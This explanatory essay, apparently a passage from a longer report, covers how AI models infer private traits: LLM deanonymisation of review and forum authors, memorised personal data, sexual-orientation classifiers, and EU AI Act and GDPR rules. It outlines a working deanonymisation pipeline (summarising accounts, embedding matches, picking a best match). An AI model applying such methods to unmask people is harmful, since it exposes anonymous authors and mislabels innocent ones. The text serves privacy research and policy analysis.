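Giving a model a list of possible authors improves its accuracy, but can lead it to name the wrong person when the true author is not listed. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the public list of 3,672 ICML reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The prompt said that the author must be on the list, but 16% of the reviews were by people who were not, so any name the model chose from the list for those reviews had to be wrong. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* uses a more cautious measure. It adds candidates to a set until the model's combined confidence in them reaches a threshold, then checks whether the set includes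 the true author.

Models rarely identify people who have little public writing, but they can still mistake them for someone else. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 4% of stories by authors without a profile on the book site Goodreads, and all stories by authors with more than 10,000 ratings there. Piper found that Claude could not name friends who publish little under their own names. When she pasted in one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it guessed two better-known members of the channel, one of them Piper. She suspects that friends pick up each other's writing style.

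### Searching for the author

An attacker can give a model web search or a pool of candidate profiles instead of relying on its memory. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches. In one test, a model with web search received summaries of 338 accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, with names and links removed. It correctly identified 67% of the owners, and about 90% of the names it gave were right.

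For larger tests, the researchers had a model summarise each account, used embeddings to find similar profiles, and had a stronger model pick the best match. The summaries discard most of the original wording, so this method relies mainly on what people say about their jobs, interests and lives. Among Reddit users who discussed films, it found 3% of those who had mentioned just one of the same films in two sets of forums, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. It can find people even if the model has memorised nothing about them, as long as they have a second profile to match.

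Lermen and colleagues argue that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because more reasoning improved the results. The later Reddit experiment weakens this argument, since extra reasoning also helped Fable 5.2 recall people it had memorised only weakly. The models could read both profiles, which is a better reason to doubt that they needed memory.

The researchers acknowledge that their success rates may be too high for people who try to stay anonymous, since the Hacker News users, for example, had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They expect the false match rate to carry over better to such people. They estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the method would still find 9% of matchable users at 90% precision. That estimate needs a false match rate of about one in a million, but they tested only about 5,000 accounts without a match. A single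 false match among those would have cut the estimated precision to about 4%. The estimate is therefore little more than a guess when matches are this rare, although the results are much stronger when most accounts have a match.

### From a name to a sensitive trait

Naming an anonymous author can reveal traits that aren't in the text. Suppose a researcher writes an anonymous review of a paper on image compression and has also written a public blog post about living with epilepsy. Nothing in the review relates to health, so analyzing its words could not reveal the epilepsy. But once a model names the reviewer, anyone can find the post with a web search. A username can reveal just as much, because it may lead to years of comments from which a model can infer other traits.

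The model may also have stored such facts itself. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that all language models memorise some of their training data, including personal data, and that what they retain about someone depends on how well known the person is. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) presents a tool that lets people check which personal details a model connects with their name. A follow-up, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), reports that GPT-4o predicted 11 of 50 features of everyday people with at least 60% accuracy. Some of these predictions may need no stored facts, since a first name alone often suggests a person's sex.

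Magnussen and Böhme (2026) warn in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* that these details can also be false. If a model names the right author 87% of the time and a stored detail about that author is right 60% of the time, both are right in only about 52% of cases. When the name is wrong, a correct detail about the named person exposes someone who did not write the text.

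## Does the privacy risk depend on which cue the model uses?

The privacy risk depends partly on the cue. The cue determines whether a model works on new people and in which settings, and how easily someone can avoid detection. The cue matters much less to someone the model labels wrongly, because a false label can do harm whenever someone believes it.

### If the cue is only make-up

Kosinski and Wang argue that grooming choices people make unconsciously could still expose them. They also doubt that privacy can last. Laws can restrain Facebook or American intelligence agencies, they say, but hackers, foreign agencies and start-ups with little to lose may ignore them, and few people would cover their faces around others. They conclude that gay people's safety depends on human rights and tolerance rather than privacy.

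Tolerance would help, but that is a weak reason to give up on privacy rules. Kosinski and Wang themselves mention that a rule changed after Kosinski showed in 2013 that Facebook "likes", then public by default, could reveal intimate traits. Within weeks, Facebook had switched off their public visibility.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues worry less about AI than about mass surveillance, and they give the example of the Stasi, the East German secret police, which used paper files and audiotapes. On this view, who can collect and search the photographs matters more than which part of the face a classifier uses. But even though AI may not create the danger, it removes much of the cost that used to limit it, because a classifier can sort millions of photographs on a cheap rented server, while the Stasi needed people to read its files.

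Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object to how researchers measure "gaydar". The word originally described how gay people signalled to one another while staying inconspicuous to everyone else. A typical experiment shows cropped faces of strangers, half of them gay, and requires a yes-or-no answer. This leaves out the social setting, the rarity of gay people and the judge's uncertainty. The score is precise, but it measures performance on a task that hardly exists outside the laboratory.

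Gelman and colleagues don't reject the experimental results, and they suggest ways to make them more meaningful. Researchers could allow a third answer for uncertain cases, or test a set of faces that all belong to straight people. Signals also vary between groups. They mention metrosexual men and working-class Midwestern women, some of whom look gay to others but are not.

The same paper distinguishes "active" gaydar, in which members of a group send each other coded signals, from "passive" gaydar, in which outsiders notice signals that were not meant for them. This distinction is a better argument for treating grooming as private than the claim that people choose it unconsciously. If a man dresses so that other gay men will recognise him, a classifier that detects the same signal in his photograph reveals it to people he did not mean it for.

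Wang and Kosinski trained their classifier on people who had publicly stated which sex they were looking for. Someone who hides his orientation may avoid the signals that such people send, so the classifier might work worst on the people whom exposure would harm most. Unconscious habits could still give him away, but the study did not test this.

### What each cue makes possible

The table compares the main kinds of cue from the point of view of someone who wants to find out a stranger's sensitive traits.

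| Cue | Does it work on new people? | Does it work in new settings? | Can a person hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection artifact | No | No | There is nothing to hide |
| Self-presentation | Yes | Where customs are similar | Yes, at a cost |
| Stable bodily feature | Yes | Probably | Hardly |
| Clues in what someone writes | Yes | Wherever people mention similar things | Yes, if they notice the clues |
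| Facts a model has memorised about someone | Only if they were in its training data | Wherever the model recognises them | Only by preventing recognition |

A classifier that recognises how one website compresses its pictures reveals nothing about people photographed in the street. It could work on a buyer's own photographs if they contain the same compression artifact, but it would usually tell the buyer little new. For example, if the artifact shows that a picture came from a dating site for gay men, the buyer could learn the same thing from the site's name.

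A model that relies on self-presentation can reveal sensitive traits of strangers, but its owner would need to keep collecting new examples, because fashions change and people hold the camera differently on Tinder and Instagram. A lesbian who removes every revealing detail from her photographs to hide from the model also makes herself harder for other lesbians to recognise.

A stable bodily feature would be the most dangerous cue. A classifier that used one could work on passport photographs and security camera images, including those taken before such classifiers existed, and people could do little to hide the feature. However, the evidence for this kind of cue is the weakest. Nobody has tested a sexual orientation classifier on standardised photographs, and the laboratory study of politics found only a weak signal, which may not be purely bodily. Whether classifiers use face shape therefore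 matters for privacy, even though a grooming cue is enough to expose some people.

### Correct exposure and false labels

Privacy debates often focus on correct predictions, which can out someone against their will. A wrong prediction can also lead to someone losing a job or getting a visit from the police. A better classifier makes outing more common without necessarily reducing the harm from wrong predictions.

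Gelman and colleagues imagine a population in which 4% of people are gay, and a classifier that correctly labels 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people. The table applies those figures to 10,000 people and adds a second classifier that labels a random 10% of people as gay.

| | 90% accurate classifier | Useless classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gay people labelled gay | 360 | 40 |
| Straight people labelled gay | 960 | 960 |

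The accurate classifier exposes nine times as many gay people as the useless one, but both mislabel the same number of straight people. If critics show that a classifier relies on an artifact, they show that it resembles the useless one. That is reassuring for most of the 400 gay people. It helps the 960 mislabeled straight people, and the 40 gay people whom the useless classifier labels correctly by luck, only if whoever uses the classifier hears about it and stops believing the labels.

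Users' beliefs depend on a product's reputation, which may have little to do with its accuracy. An article from McGill University describes an app that analysed a selfie, told the writer that his square jawline meant he commits long term, and compared him to Dwight Eisenhower. This is harmless flattery when only the user reads it, but an employer who took such a report seriously could reject an applicant because of the shape of their jaw.

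A third kind of harm affects gay people as a group, and it does depend on the cue. Vasilovsky (2018), in *Aesthetic as genetic*, objects to the usual explanation of gaydar experiments, that gay people have facial bones more typical of the other sex. He calls this the "hegemonic interpretation" and accuses the research of "epistemological violence". A researcher who wrongly attributes a difference in make-up or camera angle to bone structure revives an old stereotype, even if nobody uses the classifier on a real person.

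### Which inferences people accept

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked 18 regular ChatGPT users how they felt about inferences drawn from their own chat histories. A program extracted facts from each person's messages and used a language model to draw conclusions that the person had not stated. Participants rated 215 of these conclusions, about 12 each. They picked half themselves, and the program added others that it flagged as especially sensitive.

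Participants were more curious than distressed, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inaccurate inferences were much more likely to bother them. They were uncomfortable with 22 of the roughly 34 inferences they rated inaccurate (about 65%), compared with 15 of the 166 they rated accurate (9%). Accurate inferences could be more serious, though. One participant felt that an accurate inference about legal records and gender identity was "a little bit of a violation" in the current political climate.

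How the system reached its conclusion also mattered to people. Average comfort was 3.17 for inferences they found intrusive but unsurprising, and 1.74 for those they found both intrusive and surprising. In interviews, 15 of the 18 participants raised concerns about how the system could have known something. Many also objected when it mistook a task for a statement about themselves. One participant had brainstormed ideas for a class on acting for business, and the system concluded that acting was a personal interest.

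Participants' comfort varied most with who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for ChatGPT's provider using it to improve later conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Relationships were the most sensitive subject, and interests the least. The participants were mostly young Americans who knew AI well, and Monteiro and colleagues caution that their program only approximates what a commercial system might infer. The participants also faced no consequences, so their ratings are weak evidence of how someone would feel after losing a job because of an inference.

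### A ban regardless of accuracy

Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, want lawmakers to prohibit such inferences altogether. They define physiognomic AI as the use of software to infer or rank people's character, abilities, legally protected status or future from their physical or behavioural characteristics. The definition includes behaviour, so a company could not avoid the ban by showing that its classifier responds to smiles rather than bone structure.

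They argue that judging character from appearance is both unjust and "epistemologically impossible", so more data cannot fix it. For the same reason, they reject safeguards such as consent and human review. They ask readers to imagine officials measuring skulls with calipers throughout public life, a practice that would be unacceptable even if each official had a supervisor.

Stark and Hutson also argue that if regulators had to prove that each product does not work, every case would become a dispute about evidence, which would favour the developers. They therefore want consumer law to declare the whole practice unfair and deceptive. There are precedents; the Californian city of Azusa, for example, forbids anyone to practise phrenology, the reading of character from the skull, for a fee.

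Stark and Hutson go too far when they write that these technologies predict no better than random number generators. The laboratory study of politics is evidence against that, though the signal it found is far too weak for a reliable judgement about one person. A ban justified by the claim that such inference is impossible would also lose its basis if a classifier turned out to work. The argument from injustice is stronger because it would still hold, and for traits such as sexual orientation, an accurate classifier is more dangerous than a useless one.

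The definition is also too broad. It covers programs that estimate age from faces to keep children off gambling sites, because they infer a protected status from a physical characteristic. Many people who oppose detecting sexual orientation would want to allow these programs.

### What EU law prohibits

The European Union has chosen a narrower ban. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited systems that categorise individuals by using their biometric data to deduce or infer any of these traits:

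- race
- political opinions
- trade union membership
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- sex life or sexual orientation

Stark and Hutson note that the EU's data protection authorities called in 2021 for a similar ban, which would also have covered gender. The Act's list omits gender, health and personality, so the list alone would not prohibit scoring LinkedIn photographs for conscientiousness.

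The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, for example to check that a training set represents different ethnic groups. It also does not cover categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which would normally include those built for academic studies like Wang and Kosinski's.

This ban applies to systems meant to infer a listed trait, regardless of their accuracy, so selling one would be illegal even if it guessed at random. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines give the example of a system that sorts social media users by their assumed political orientation, based on the photographs they upload.

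The cue matters because the ban covers only systems that use biometric data, meaning data obtained by technically processing someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The guidelines exclude sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as headscarves and crosses, or by their activity on social media. The ban therefore does not cover a language model that infers religion from written comments. A company could also argue in court that its face classifier relies on glasses, but that defence would probably fail if the system turns the whole face into an embedding.

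The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers text as well as images. Article 9 prohibits organisations from processing personal data that reveal political opinions, religion or ethnic origin, or that concern health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. An ordinary photograph does not automatically count as sensitive data, but a record that labels the person in it as gay does.

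In case C-184/20, the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the article also protects data that reveal a trait indirectly. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. These included the name of the person's spouse or partner, which could let a reader deduce the person's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing such data counts as processing sensitive data.

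Under later rulings, the inference need not be correct or certain. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority (C-252/21), the court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is true, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In a 2024 case (C-21/23), it treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data, although the customer might have been buying the medicine for someone else. Other parts of the GDPR do require organisations to keep personal data accurate and give people a right to have false data corrected.

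It is less clear how weak the link between data and a sensitive trait can be for Article 9 to apply. A partner's name or an order for medicine is strong evidence, but a good enough model might find weak evidence of politics or health in almost any photograph or message. If all such evidence counted, Article 9 would apply to most personal data.

### Proposed changes in late 2026

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending both laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The AI Act changes have passed. The European Parliament approved them in June 2026. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The changes keep the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).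 They also add a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create fake nude pictures of people.

The GDPR changes are still a proposal. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data and to allow sensitive data to be used in AI training and biometric verification, with safeguards. Negotiations cannot start until the Parliament agrees its own position. The campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament.

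The most important proposal for inferred traits would exempt the development and operation of AI from Article 9. According to a note by the presidency of the Council of the EU, the exemption should apply only when an organisation does not aim to process sensitive data but some remain in the system anyway. The EU's data protection authorities asked for a clearer definition of its scope, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. In comments to the Council, Latvia objected that a special rule for one technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

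The exemption would make an organisation's purpose decisive, although the 2023 ruling had treated purpose as irrelevant to whether the prohibition applies. Neither the model's accuracy nor the cue it uses would affect whether the exemption applies. It would not help a company selling a tool to identify gay people, but it might help the maker of a general chatbot that infers a user's illness from a question about hotel refrigerators. The presidency's description refers to sensitive data that are "residually processed", and it is unclear whether this includes a trait that the model infers.
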